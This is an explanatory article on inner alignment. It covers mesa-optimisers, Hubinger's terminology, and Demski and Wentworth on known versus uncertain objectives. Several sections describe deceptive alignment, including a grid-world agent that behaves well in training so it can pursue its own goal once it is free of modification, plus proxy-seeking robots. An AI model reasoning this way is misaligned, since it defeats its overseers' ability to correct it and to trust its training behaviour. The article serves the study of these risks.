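# Definitions of inner alignment for fixed-objective search and for optimisation under uncertainty

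## Base optimisers, mesa-optimisers and the original definition

In AI safety research, inner alignment is the match between the goal a trained system pursues and the objective its designers trained it on. Outer alignment is the match between that objective and what the designers want. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) set out the definitions of both terms that later disputes start from. Researchers now apply the terms to different kinds of optimisation, including searches in which the given information determines every candidate's score and learning problems in which some of the information needed for a score is missing. Whether one definition can cover all of these depends on what the original one meant.

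### Training as selection

A programmer builds a machine learning system by choosing a family of possible models, an objective function that scores their performance, and a learning algorithm that looks for a model with a good score. She does not write out the system's behaviour rule by rule. The family is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. The usual learning algorithm is gradient descent, which starts from more or less random parameters and repeatedly makes a small change calculated to improve the score on some training data. Each setting of the parameters is a different model, so training is a search through a space of models that stops at one that scores well.

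Hubinger and colleagues call the process that does this selecting the base optimiser, and they call the score it uses the base objective. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, the base objective is generally the total reward the system can expect. Natural selection is also, at least to a first approximation, a base optimiser over organisms, with inclusive genetic fitness as its base objective.

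A trained model may or may not be an optimiser itself. "Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" (of outputs, plans, policies or the like) for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its effects on the world. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, and somebody searched through possible designs to arrive at it, but the cap itself runs no search. Image classifiers generally don't either. A network that predicts the outcomes of several plans and picks the one that does best by some internal standard is an optimiser. If training produced that network, it is a mesa-optimiser, and the internal standard is its mesa-objective. The prefix, which the paper glosses as Greek for "below", was chosen as the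 counterpart of "meta", and the name refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it. Whether explicit search is the right requirement is disputed.

Why would training ever produce such a thing? The paper's main argument is about variety. Suppose an environment comes in $N$ instances, each of which calls for a completely different policy (a rule for choosing actions). The base optimiser has a budget of $P$ bits of optimisation power, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. A model that can do $x$ bits of search for itself at run time costs $f(x)$ of that budget, and the remainder has to stretch over all $N$ instances. Each instance then receives

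$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

bits in total, and the assumption is that the base optimiser settles on the $x$ that makes this largest. If $f$ is smooth, one more bit of run-time search brings a gain of $1-f'(x)/N$, so adding search pays until its marginal cost reaches $N$. In a varied environment $N$ is large, and the work shifts from training into the model. Tic-tac-toe is at the other end: a short list of rules plays it perfectly and search adds nothing. A bias towards simple models pushes in the same direction as variety, because a program that finds a path through any maze can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. The authors describe the formula as a toy model with questionable assumptions. It gives a direction of pressure and no estimate of how strong that pressure is in real training.

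Nobody specifies the mesa-objective. If one assumes that the mesa-optimiser finds the best policy by its own lights, the relation between the two objectives is

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_{\theta})\big],\qquad \pi_{\theta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\pi_{\theta}$ for the policy that a model with those parameters computes. The mesa-objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$ appears only in the right-hand expression. The base objective scores the policy, so two models that act alike in training get the same score however much their mesa-objectives differ. For example, suppose the base objective rewards a lamp being on, and the lamp turns on only when a button is pressed, always ten seconds later. A model that maximises button presses and a model that maximises lamplight will both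 press the button as often as they can. The ten-second delay is evidence that the reward comes from the lamp, so the environment contains information that separates the two objectives, but selection on behaviour does not use it.

A system's behavioural objective is what it appears to be pursuing, which is all an outside observer can judge. Hubinger and colleagues define it as the objective that "perfect inverse reinforcement learning" would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning infers, from a record of behaviour, a reward function that the behaviour serves. Everything has a behavioural objective in this sense, even a bottle cap, since one can always write down a function that gives 1 when the system does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. A bottle cap's behavioural objective amounts to little more than this. Hubinger and colleagues expect more from a mesa-optimiser, because its search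 pushes its behaviour in a consistent direction, though they present this as a reasonable assumption that needs further work.

The inner alignment problem is to eliminate the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, and the outer alignment problem is to eliminate the gap between the base objective and the programmers' intended goal. The inner problem arises only where there is a mesa-optimiser, and "Risks from Learned Optimization" leaves open the possibility that preventing mesa-optimisers may be easier than aligning them. "Gap" is a loose word here, because the base objective ranks whole models while the mesa-objective ranks the outputs of one model, so the two functions can't be compared directly. One can compare the behaviour that each favours over some range of situations, and the paper's finer distinctions all depend on which range that is.

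### Robust, pseudo- and deceptive alignment

Suppose an agent learns to navigate mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In every training maze the doors are red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" are the same objective on those mazes. The agent is then tested in a maze with blue doors and a few red objects that are not doors. If it reliably heads for the blue doors, it is robustly aligned, meaning that its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective across distributions and not just on the training distribution. If it competently navigates to the red objects, it is pseudo-aligned, meaning that the two objectives agreed on past training data but differ elsewhere. If it fails to get anywhere, its abilities have broken down, and its behaviour is little evidence about its goal.

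Hubinger and colleagues sort pseudo-alignment by its cause, using cleaning robots as examples. In proxy alignment, the mesa-objective is something that correlates with clean floors in training. A robot that maximises the number of dusty floors it has swept will scatter the dust and sweep again if it gets the chance, and one that maximises the dust in its vacuum cleaner may collect soil from a potted plant. Approximate alignment occurs when a network cannot represent the base objective exactly and learns something close to it. An example of suboptimality alignment is a robot whose mesa-objective is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence, and whose world model wrongly implies that collecting dirt destroys it. The robot cleans well because of this mistake and will stop cleaning if it corrects it.

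The paper uses human beings as an existence proof. Evolution selected brains for genetic fitness, and those brains search for ways to get food, company and comfort. People do not generally care how common their alleles are, and some decide not to have children. The paper cautions against using the analogy as more than an illustration. This seems right, since evolution shapes brains only indirectly, through DNA, whereas gradient descent sets a network's parameters directly.

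*Risks from Learned Optimization* describes deceptive alignment as the most worrying form of pseudo-alignment. The mesa-optimiser has a model of the base objective and scores well on it only as a means to a different mesa-objective. In the paper's example, on a grid of nine squares, the base objective is to reach corner A in as few steps as possible, and the agent's mesa-objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and the first two are training. If the agent departs from the best route to A during training, the base optimiser replaces its objective with the base objective. An agent that goes straight to B therefore gets there only once, while one that goes to A in both training episodes and to B afterwards gets there three times. An agent that knows these facts and plans over all five episodes will take the best route to A throughout training.

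Deceptive alignment requires three conditions. The mesa-objective must extend across parameter updates, since an agent that cares only about the present episode has no reason to delay pursuing its objective. The agent must be able to model that training selects it for some base objective, and must have some idea of what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end eventually. Where all three hold, good training scores stop being evidence about the mesa-objective, and the pressure on that objective to change largely disappears. Training on a few mazes with blue doors would expose the red-seeking agent and might well correct it, but more training on a deceptive agent may only improve its model of what scores well. Robust alignment requires the base objective to shape the mesa-objective itself, either by being built into it or by being represented in the agent's model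 of the world, where the mesa-objective can point to it. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) calls deceptive alignment a hypothetical phenomenon and its own analysis of it speculative.

### The restatement of 2020

The paper had described pseudo-alignment as a case where capabilities might generalise while the objective does not. Some people took that phrase as the meaning of inner alignment, whether or not a mesa-optimiser was involved. Hubinger (2020) tried to settle the usage with a set of linked definitions in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum on 9 November.

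| Term | Applies to | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Impact alignment | An agent | It takes no actions that people would judge bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic |
| Intent alignment | An agent | A policy that did perfectly by its behavioural objective would be impact aligned with humans |
| Outer alignment | An objective function | Every model that performs optimally on it, "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data", is intent aligned |
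| Inner alignment | A mesa-optimiser | A policy that did perfectly by its mesa-objective would be impact aligned with the base objective |
| Objective robustness | An agent | A policy that did perfectly by its behavioural objective would be impact aligned with the base objective |
| Capability robustness | An agent | It performs well on its behavioural objective even outside the training distribution |

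In the table, "impact aligned with the base objective" extends a term that Hubinger had defined by human judgement. It presumably means that the policy does nothing that is bad by the base objective. The reference to a perfect policy matters because an objective can be harmless when the agent pursuing it is weak. One reader of the post gave the example of a robot built to beat him at chess. A weak robot looks for good moves, but a strong enough one might find that drugging his tea works better. On Hubinger's final wording, the weak robot already fails intent alignment, because the optimal policy for its objective includes drugging the tea.

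The definitions fit together in three implications:

1. Inner alignment implies objective robustness.
2. Outer alignment and objective robustness together imply intent alignment.
3. Intent alignment and capability robustness together imply impact alignment.

For the first, Hubinger reasons that a mesa-optimiser's behavioural objective should match its mesa-objective, since the mesa-objective produces it. If the mesa-objective is aligned with the base objective, the behavioural objective is too. For the second, outer alignment means that the base objective captures what people care about, and objective robustness aligns the behavioural objective with the base objective. The third adds competence, so that a system with a good goal also pursues it effectively in unfamiliar conditions and does not do things people would judge bad.

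Inner alignment is thus sufficient for objective robustness but not necessary, because a model with no internal search has no mesa-objective to align. A maze agent made entirely of reflexes could head for doors of every colour, and it would be objective robust without being inner aligned. The sufficiency claim assumes that the mesa-optimiser searches well enough for its behaviour to reveal its mesa-objective. This assumption fails for the robot that cleans because it believes cleaning destroys dirt. To an observer its objective is a clean floor, but its search ranks plans by how little stuff they leave in existence. A mesa-optimiser with the right objective and a similar false belief could presumably appear to pursue the wrong objective.

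Outer and inner alignment together are therefore not enough for safe behaviour. They produce intent alignment, but impact alignment also requires capability robustness. For example, an agent may search for the right door and still walk into a kind of pit that was not in any of its training mazes.

Under this scheme, training a model to maximise paperclips is an outer alignment failure, because no amount of data would make that objective a good one. Deceptive alignment is an inner alignment failure if deception requires a mesa-optimiser, and a failure of objective robustness otherwise. Objective robustness also covers the broader usage of inner alignment failure, in which a model's capabilities generalise but its objective does not.

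### The limit of perfect training and infinite data

The clause about perfect training and infinite data makes outer alignment a property of the objective function alone, so failures caused by too little data or a flawed search don't count as outer alignment failures. In the red-door example, infinite data would include blue doors, and a red-seeking agent would score badly on them, so it could not be optimal in the limit. The reward for reaching doors is therefore outer aligned (if doors are what the designers want), and the failure has to be one of inner alignment or objective robustness. Perfect training likewise rules out every case in which the base optimiser stopped at a mediocre model although a better one was available.

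In the discussion under the post, readers pressed Hubinger on what the limit means. A model sees only finitely many inputs, so a table of memorised answers could achieve perfect loss on its training set. If such a table is not intent aligned, then no objective function would meet the definition of outer alignment. Hubinger answered that the model must give the optimal answer on every input it is ever given, in deployment as well as in training. This rules out a table that covers only the training set, but it also makes outer alignment depend on inputs that do not yet exist when training ends, so nobody could verify it at that point. For reinforcement learning, he required the optimal policy in the environment that the model actually experiences. He conceded that the original reward function may not be well defined over the whole world, and he thought outer alignment starts to break down as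 a concept in that case.

### The missing mathematics

One reviewer of the post complained more generally that most of its definitions were confusing because they lacked mathematics, and asked for notation and at least a very simple toy model. The reviewer found impact alignment clear enough, since it is the problem everyone is trying to solve. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, has made much the same criticism of the whole field, which she says has "too much hand-waving and philosophizing and too little hard math".

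The reviewer's first example was "perfect inverse reinforcement learning", on which the definition of the behavioural objective depends, and with it those of intent alignment, objective robustness and capability robustness. Hubinger and colleagues note that one cannot generally deduce a unique reward function from an agent's behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any record of behaviour and has no unique optimal policy. The bottle-cap function, which gives 1 for whatever the system in fact does, also fits any record. If that is the behavioural objective, every system pursues it perfectly in every environment, so capability robustness is automatic and intent alignment becomes equivalent to impact alignment. More data from the same environment does not help, because both functions would fit even a complete record. Observing the agent in a range of environments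 can rule out some candidates, and the 2019 paper points to research along those lines, but excluding the trivial answers still requires a further criterion, such as a preference for simple reward functions, and the definitions do not include one.

"Performs well" in the definition of capability robustness is similarly underspecified. The no-free-lunch theorems in learning theory imply that no learner can do well on data that may differ from its training data in any way, so the definition needs some limit on how far deployment can differ from training. The reviewer also brought up an AI researcher who means well but unwittingly builds a dangerous AI. Her goals are good and the result is a catastrophe, so by the third implication she must lack capability robustness. The reviewer could not say in what sense she lacks it, since she may be excellent at her work.

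Hubinger had written that he meant the optimal policy mainly in an intuitive sense, as what an agent would do if it never made mistakes. That may be enough to sort clear cases like the paperclip maximiser, but the objection has more force in unclear ones. Exact definitions would have to specify which reward functions are candidates and how to weigh them, which situations count, and how much the base optimiser knows about them. These details differ between kinds of optimisation. The 2019 definition assumes a base optimiser that scores models on a sample of data and a mesa-optimiser that then has to act beyond that sample. This leaves open whether inner alignment means the same thing when everything needed to score a candidate is given, or when no amount of search could make up for missing information.

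## Optimising a known score and optimising under uncertainty

In fixed-objective search, an optimiser has a set $X$ of candidates and a function $f$ that it can compute for each of them, and it looks for

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x\in X} f(x).$$

A route planner with a complete street map is a simple case of optimising a known score, because the map determines the length of every route. If the planner returns a longer route than necessary, it either ran out of time or searched badly. With enough computing time, it could list all the routes and take the shortest.

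In optimisation under uncertainty, a candidate's score also depends on facts the optimiser does not have. The score is then $f(x,\theta)$, where $x$ is the candidate and $\theta$ represents the missing facts. For example, if the fastest route depends on tomorrow's traffic, $\theta$ is that traffic, and more computation on the same map will not reveal it. The planner may have an exact model of how traffic affects each route and still have no single score for any of them.

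The alignment researcher Abram Demski (2021) drew this distinction in the discussion under his post *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*. He was replying to fellow researcher John Wentworth, who had argued that only failures of search should be called inner alignment problems. Demski thought the two of them had different kinds of optimisation in mind. Wentworth's usage fits problems that come with "all the pieces needed to score domain items", which Demski calls well-defined optimisation. Demski took his own usage, and Hubinger's, to be about problems where some of those pieces are missing.

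### A robot in a maze

Suppose designers train a robot in mazes where a green arrow always marks the exit. They want it to leave promptly, so a quick exit scores 100 and delays lower the score. Policy E heads for the exit, policy G heads for the green arrow, and policy C collects coins before leaving. After training, someone may move the arrow to a dead end.

| Policy | Arrow at the exit (training) | Arrow moved | Expected score if the arrow moves with probability 10% |
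|---|---|---|---|
| E: seeks the exit | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| G: seeks the arrow | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| C: collects coins first | 80 | 80 | 80 |

If the objective is the training score, this is a fixed-objective search with two best answers, E and G. A perfect search may return either, and only C would be a mistake. More training in the same mazes can't separate E from G, because they score the same in every one. If the objective is how well the robot will do after training, this is optimisation under uncertainty, and $\theta$ is the future position of the arrow.

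### Turning one problem into the other

A prior over $\theta$ removes the unknown. An optimiser that can say how probable each value of $\theta$ is can average over them:

$$F(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}\big[f(x,\theta)\big]=\sum_{\theta}p(\theta)\,f(x,\theta).$$

The new function $F$ depends on $x$ alone, so maximising it is a fixed-objective search. With a 10% chance that the arrow moves, G's expected score is $0.9\times 100+0.1\times 0=90$, which breaks the tie and leaves E as the only best answer.

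If the arrow moves with probability $q$ instead of 10%, the expected scores are 100 for E, $100(1-q)$ for G and 80 for C. E comes first for every $q$ above zero, because it never scores lower than G and sometimes scores higher. G is better than C when $q$ is below 0.2 and worse when $q$ is above it. If the robot's network were too small to represent E, a designer should therefore choose G if they expected the arrow to move one time in ten, and C if they expected it to move one time in three.

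The training scores do not contain $q$, because the arrow never moved in training. Either somebody supplies $q$ from knowledge of where the robot will work, or the learning method in effect supplies it by preferring some policies to others. A preference for shorter programs would also break the tie, possibly in favour of G.

Wentworth also mentions removing $\theta$ by taking a worst case or a quantile instead of an average. In their worst cases, E scores 100, C scores 80 and G scores 0, so E still wins but C now beats G, and this ranking requires no prior. The same table of outcomes can therefore produce different fixed objectives, and somebody has to choose between them.

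Demski accepts that, given a prior, one can always turn optimisation under uncertainty into plain optimisation, as long as the calculation is feasible. He still wants to keep the two concepts separate, mainly because people who face uncertainty often don't make this conversion, and often couldn't.

### When nobody can compute the average

In the maze, the sum over $\theta$ has two terms. If a hundred independent yes-or-no facts about the robot's future surroundings affected its score, the sum would have $2^{100}$ terms, or about $10^{30}$. Sampling is the usual way to avoid computing the full sum, but a sample can miss the cases that matter. If the arrow moves in 10% of mazes, twenty random draws have about a 12% chance of containing no moved arrow, in which case E and G tie again. If the arrow moves in one maze in ten thousand, a sample of a thousand has about a 90% chance of containing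 no moved arrow.

Demski's main example is ordinary machine learning. Engineers want a model that will be accurate on new data. They generally can't write down a function that expresses this aim and can run on a computer, so they optimise substitutes, such as the score on a training set plus a penalty for complicated models. None of these equals the model's expected accuracy in use. Demski points out that anyone who could compute the true expectation probably wouldn't be looking for a model, since they could calculate the best decision directly in each case. An engineer who did write down a prior would still have to approximate the average it implies, probably by ordinary training, so even after the reduction they would be using a method that doesn't compute an expectation.

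Early stopping is his clearest evidence that the training score is only a substitute. An engineer halts training before the score reaches its maximum, often because performance on held-out examples has begun to fall. Suppose an early version of a model scores 95 on its training mazes and 90 on held-out ones, and a later version scores 99 and 82. A search for the highest training score should return the later version, but the engineer keeps the earlier one. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, also interferes with optimising the training score. If that score were the real objective, we would expect engineers to adopt only changes that help the search find higher scores. In practice, they sometimes prefer a lower-scoring model because how they obtained it gives them reason to expect it to work well.

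The engineer in this example can reasonably be described as switching to another fixed objective, the held-out score. But that score is also a substitute. It is calculated from a finite set of mazes that may all have their arrows in the usual place, so an engineer who trusted it completely could overfit to it too. Demski claims that people use such methods "because they work well", and may never settle on a quantity that the whole procedure maximises. This seems right as a description of practice, but a theorist might still find such a quantity and use it to explain why early stopping works.

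If this is right, it is also harder to sort failures into bad objectives and imperfect searches. Stopping training early makes the search imperfect if the goal is to maximise the training score, but engineers do it on purpose. They do so partly because optimising hard for an imperfect measure tends to make it a worse measure, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

### Regret without a prior

Online convex optimisation is Demski's example of a problem where information is missing and nobody has to state a prior. *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014) credits the name to Zinkevich in 2003 and the setting to earlier work by Gordon. Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, describes it as a repeated game. In round $t$ a player picks a point $x_t$ from a convex set $\mathcal{K}$, meaning a set that contains every mixture of its members. The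 player learns the round's cost function $f_t$ only after choosing, and incurs a cost of $f_t(x_t)$. The cost functions are convex, so the cost of a mixture of two choices is never more than the same mixture of their costs. They may come from an adversary that reacts to the player's choices or, as the 2014 survey notes, they may be random draws from a distribution.

The player's regret after $T$ rounds is

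$$\mathrm{regret}_T=\max_{u\in\mathcal{K}}\,\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[f_t(x_t)-f_t(u)\big].$$

Here $u$ is a single choice that the player could have made in every round, and the sum is the player's total cost minus the total cost of $u$. The maximum selects the $u$ with the lowest total cost in hindsight, since that leaves the largest gap. (Lower is better here, unlike with the maze scores.) Hazan then takes the largest regret over all permitted sequences of costs, so regret is a property of the player's algorithm rather than of a single run.

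For example, a delivery firm splits its vans each day between a northern and a southern route, one of which will be jammed. Its loss is the fraction of vans caught in the jam. The firm starts with equal weights on the two routes, divides a route's weight by three whenever that route jams, and sends out vans in proportion to the weights.

| Day | Jammed route | Share sent north | Firm's cost | Cost if all go north | Cost if all go south |
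|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | 1/2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | South | 1/4 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | South | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | 1.75 | 1 | 2 |

Sending a fixed share $x$ of the vans north every day would have cost $2-x$ in total, so the best fixed choice was to send them all north, at a cost of 1. The firm's regret is $1.75-1=0.75$. Regret compares the firm with that fixed choice, not with a firm that guessed the clear route every morning and so had a cost of 0. No rule could match perfect guessing against an adversary that jams whichever route has more vans, since at least half the vans would be stuck every day.

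An algorithm does well by this standard if its regret grows more slowly than $T$, because the average gap per round then shrinks to zero. The firm's rule fails because, if the jams alternate between the routes, its cost is 1.25 every two days, compared with 1 for a fixed route, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of days. It would need to react less sharply to each jam as the number of days increases. *A Linearly Convergent Conditional Gradient Algorithm* (2013) gives the best attainable growth as proportional to $\sqrt{T}$ for general convex costs, and to $\log T$ if every cost function is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount. At the first rate, ignoring constants, ten thousand rounds produce a regret of about 100, or 0.01 per round.

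These guarantees need some assumptions, though much weaker ones than a prior. The losses must be bounded, since otherwise an adversary could make the first loss enormous and every later one so small that the player never recovers. The set of choices must also be bounded or structured. With an unstructured infinite set, the adversary could assign a high loss to whatever the player picks and zero loss to some untried choices.

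Although the firm's equal starting weights look like a prior, a regret bound holds for every permitted sequence of costs, whether or not the weights match anybody's beliefs about traffic. A defender of the reduction can better argue that each algorithm has a definite worst-case regret, so finding the algorithm with the smallest one is a fixed-objective search over algorithms. This is one of the worst-case conversions that Wentworth had in mind. Online learning therefore shows that optimisation under uncertainty does not need a prior, but not that it can never be reduced to fixed-objective search. Demski thinks regret bounds are usually the better way to reason about such problems, and he prefers Kosoy's approach to decision theory for this reason.

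### Missing facts, missing goals and missing computation

Wentworth wrote that he was still "some combination of confused and unconvinced". He suspected that "optimisation under uncertainty" was the wrong name, because Demski's examples from machine learning did not seem to be about uncertainty in the usual sense. They felt to him closer to the pointers problem, which is the problem of making the terms of an objective refer to the right things in the world. In the maze, the designers don't know whether the arrow will move, which is a question of fact. But whether C deserves 80 points or 120 depends on how much they care about coins, and if they haven't decided, no information about arrows will settle it. An engineer who can't write down the true objective may be missing a fact or may not have decided what to value, and $\theta$ stands for both in the notation $f(x,\theta)$.

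Limits on computation also complicate the distinction. A chess position has a definite value under perfect play, but nobody can calculate it for most positions. Demski counts imperfect search as a case of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about something that follows from what one already knows. On this view, a fixed-objective search with a limited budget is also uncertain about its scores. One can still separate the two settings by asking whether unlimited computation would remove the uncertainty. It would be enough to find the value of the chess position, but not to predict where the arrow will be next year. Real optimisers are usually short of both information and computation, and Demski doubts that one can always tell which parts of a learning method act as a prior and which act as search.

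Demski suggested writing a post to clarify optimisation under uncertainty and argue that it is central, but said he did not have time then. He does not appear to have published one since. The distinction is therefore based on his comments and the examples in them, without a formal definition.

### Selection and control

In the same exchange, Demski called the distinction "my current version of the selection/control distinction". He had introduced the earlier distinction in *Selection vs Control*, a 2019 post he wrote partly in response to the definition of an optimiser in "Risks from Learned Optimization".

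His standard example of selection is simulated annealing. The algorithm constructs a candidate, such as a set of weights for a neural network, gets feedback on how good it is and tries another. After many rounds, it outputs one of them. It can try any candidate, trying one does not change the quality of the others, and only the final output matters. His standard example of control is a heat-seeking missile. It flies only one path and gets no feedback on the others. Its sensors give it partial information in flight, and each turn affects both the outcome and which turns it can make later.

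The difference affects how one measures success. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring an optimiser's power by how small a target it hits in a space of possibilities. For annealing this is fairly straightforward, since one can compare the output with a randomly chosen candidate. For a missile one must first decide which other flights were possible, and perhaps also infer its target, because it may contain no explicit representation of the goal.

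A chess program belongs to both groups. It can't take back a move in a real game, so it has a control problem, but it picks each move by examining many possible continuations, which is selection. Demski calls this the best known way to build very powerful controllers. A search algorithm can also have a control problem within its selection process. When testing a candidate takes a lot of computing time, the algorithm has to choose its next test carefully because it can't recover the time it uses.

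Demski tried several criteria for the boundary, and each of them failed on some example:

- Perfect feedback is not the mark of selection. Gradient descent usually gets noisy estimates of its score and he still classes it as selection, while a thermostat with a flawless thermometer is still a controller.
- Earlier choices need not affect later ones in a control problem. In the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payout rates. The machines never change, but every pull wins or loses real money, so the gambler has to balance learning about the machines against earning from them. Demski therefore counts it as control.
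- The best criterion he found was that selection is offline, so that only the end result matters, while control is online, so that every result along the way matters. Natural selection is the counterexample, since it is plainly selection but looks more like an online process.

He ended the post "still somewhat confused", and suggested that the two words may describe kinds of analysis more than kinds of system.

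The 2021 distinction differs in substance from the 2019 one. In 2019 Demski classed gradient descent firmly as selection, and in 2021 it was his leading example of optimisation under uncertainty. *Selection vs Control* already connects these views. One can look at a learning algorithm from outside and ask how its one output will perform in the true environment, as researchers do when they measure generalisation error. During training, the designers of the maze robot can try E, G and C as often as they like. But the robot is then deployed with a single policy, wherever the arrow happens to be, so from this point of view the training run had only one attempt, like the missile. The thermostat with perfect readings is the reverse case, a controller with very little information missing. So the two distinctions overlap but are not the same. This also matters for the original definition of a mesa-optimiser,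 which covers selection and excludes pure control.

### Searching a map and searching the territory

About a month after the exchange with Demski, Wentworth proposed distinguishing the two kinds of optimisation by where the candidates are. In his example, somebody has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that does not outweigh a reference weight. She can use a balance to compare each rock with the reference weight and then with the best rock so far, keeping the better one. Or she can weigh every rock first, enter the masses in a spreadsheet and run the same procedure on the numbers. The first method searches the rocks themselves, which are the territory, and the second searches the recorded masses, which are a map of it. Both can use the same algorithm, so the two kinds of optimisation need not differ in how they search.

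Making a map takes effort, but she can reuse it. Once the masses are in a spreadsheet, she can also use them to answer questions nobody had thought of when she weighed the rocks. But she relies on more assumptions. The scale may drift during the weighing, or she may pick up the wrong rock at the end. Searching the territory avoids these errors because it uses only the comparisons it makes. The map also has to record the right property, since a spreadsheet of masses doesn't help her find the prettiest rock.

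This division is separate from the one between known and uncertain scores. Both ways of choosing a rock are fixed-objective searches as long as every rock can go on the balance. Uncertainty enters when the result of a search in one place has to hold in another. The training mazes act as a map of the mazes the robot will meet later, and on that map the arrow is always at the exit. Even a perfect search of the map leaves the choice between E and G open, and one of them fails in some of the later mazes. Demski noticed in 2019 that, similarly, a controller with a search inside it looks good as a selector if it finds high-value options in its model of the world, but looks good as a controller only if those options work in the world. He thought that people who confuse selection with control are often confusing the map with the territory.

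Richard Ngo took up the older distinction between selection and control in *On Goal-Models*, a post of February 2026. He suggests that a chief executive mostly exercises control, making corrections to keep the company on course. A student who hopes to become a chief executive is too far from the goal for this, and first has to select among plans by how likely they are to succeed. Ngo thinks the standards by which people select may themselves come from a further control process, in which people adjust their lives to fit an idea of who they are, so selection is not necessarily the outer loop and control the inner one.

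A commenter under the post objected that the student's choice is still control, because she gets only one career. The commenter sees selection and control as the ends of a scale, and a problem's place on it depends on how large a gap the optimiser has to cross by relying on its model of the world. A dancer who learns six dances and lets her coach choose one has a small gap to cross, between the coach's taste and the competition judge's. A dancer who has to choose before learning any of them must also predict her own skill. The comment is short, but it links the older distinction to missing information more directly than Demski's criteria did. If the designers train the robot in the same mazes it will later have to leave, there is no gap, and the training score is the real score. The gap grows as the later mazes differ more from the training ones, and the choice between E and G then depends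 more on what the learning method assumes about the later mazes.

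## Inner alignment as a failure of the search

Wentworth's view that only failures of search should be called "inner alignment problems" goes back to his post of 31 October 2020, *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*. He argued that a good training objective and a successful search are enough to produce an aligned system, whether or not the system contains an optimiser. If he is right, an inner optimiser trained on a good objective can do harm only where the search fails. The argument can be written as a four-line proof, and most of the later dispute was about one definition in it.

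### The proof

Suppose a base optimiser selects policies by the reward they earn in training. The optimal policy is

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\Big[\sum_{t} r_t\ \Big|\ \pi\Big].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$, and the expectation is over the training distribution, meaning the situations that occur in training, weighted by how often they occur. Wentworth counts the objective as outer aligned if $\pi^{*}$ is aligned with what the designers want. Suppose training produces a policy $\pi$ that behaves badly by the designers' standards.

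1. Either $\pi$ earns the highest possible expected reward in training or it does not.
2. If it does, then an optimal policy is misaligned, so the objective was not outer aligned.
3. If it does not, some other policy would have scored higher, and the base optimiser failed to find it.
4. So if the objective was outer aligned, the search was imperfect.

None of these steps mentions a mesa-optimiser. Wentworth said in the comments that he could replace "inner alignment" with "silly beans" and the argument would still hold.

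The notation treats $\pi^{*}$ as a single policy, but several policies may tie for optimal. In the maze where a green arrow always marks the exit during training, policy E (which seeks the exit) and policy G (which seeks the arrow) both score 100, but the designers want only E. Step 2 needs every optimal policy to be aligned. Wentworth intends this, writing in *Confucianism in AI Alignment*, a follow-up from November 2020, that outer alignment "contains an implicit 'for all' quantifier". One commenter on the October post preferred a weaker condition, under which an objective is right if at least one aligned model is optimal for it. The proof then fails, because a perfect search may return G.

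Step 2 also covers only policies with exactly the top score, which real searches seldom find, and a shortfall of even one point could be enough for a disaster. The follow-up post strengthens the condition by requiring that the objective give a high value only to parameters that would perform well in practice. This makes the result more useful for imperfect searches. For example, if every policy within ten points of the maximum is aligned, a misaligned result means that the search fell more than ten points short.

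### Birth control and masturbation

Wentworth's main illustration treats evolution as the base optimiser and the ancestral human environment as the training distribution. He starts with a virus, which does no optimising of its own. It may spread quickly among the rodents of one Pacific island but poorly on the mainland. Since there is no inner optimiser, he calls this purely an outer failure, in which fitness on the island was a poor proxy for fitness elsewhere.

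Wentworth groups birth control with the virus, as a failure of the objective. Contraceptive pills did not exist in the ancestral environment, so a disposition to want them did not reduce fitness there. Even a perfect search for ancestral fitness could therefore have produced people who use the pill. Masturbation is different because it was always available. It presumably wasted a little reproductive effort, though too little for evolution to remove it quickly. A human at the true optimum of ancestral fitness probably wouldn't do it, so its persistence means that evolution stopped short of the optimum, which Wentworth calls a true inner alignment failure.

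In the maze, G is like birth control because it has a perfect training score and goes wrong only when the arrow moves. Policy C, which collects coins before leaving, is like masturbation. It loses 20 points in training, so a better search would have replaced it.

One reader, who noted that he had no medical training, suggested that masturbation might clear out ageing sperm or have health benefits, so it may not have reduced fitness at all. If so, it is compatible with a perfect search and no longer illustrates a failed one. The proof still holds, but the example shows that Wentworth's classification depends on facts about scores that may be hard to establish. His classification also differs greatly from the usage in "Risks from Learned Optimization". Under that 2019 definition, birth control and masturbation are the same kind of failure, regardless of how long each temptation has existed,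 because in both cases people pursue things other than genetic fitness.

### Deception under perfect search

Wentworth applies the same two cases to a deceptively aligned system. If the system has the highest possible training score, the failure is an outer one, because the objective gives the top score to a system that will behave badly. If another policy would have scored higher, the system was selected because the search was imperfect. The deceptive agent on the nine-square grid has a perfect training record, so given a perfect search it is an outer failure in Wentworth's sense, although the 2019 paper counts it as an inner one.

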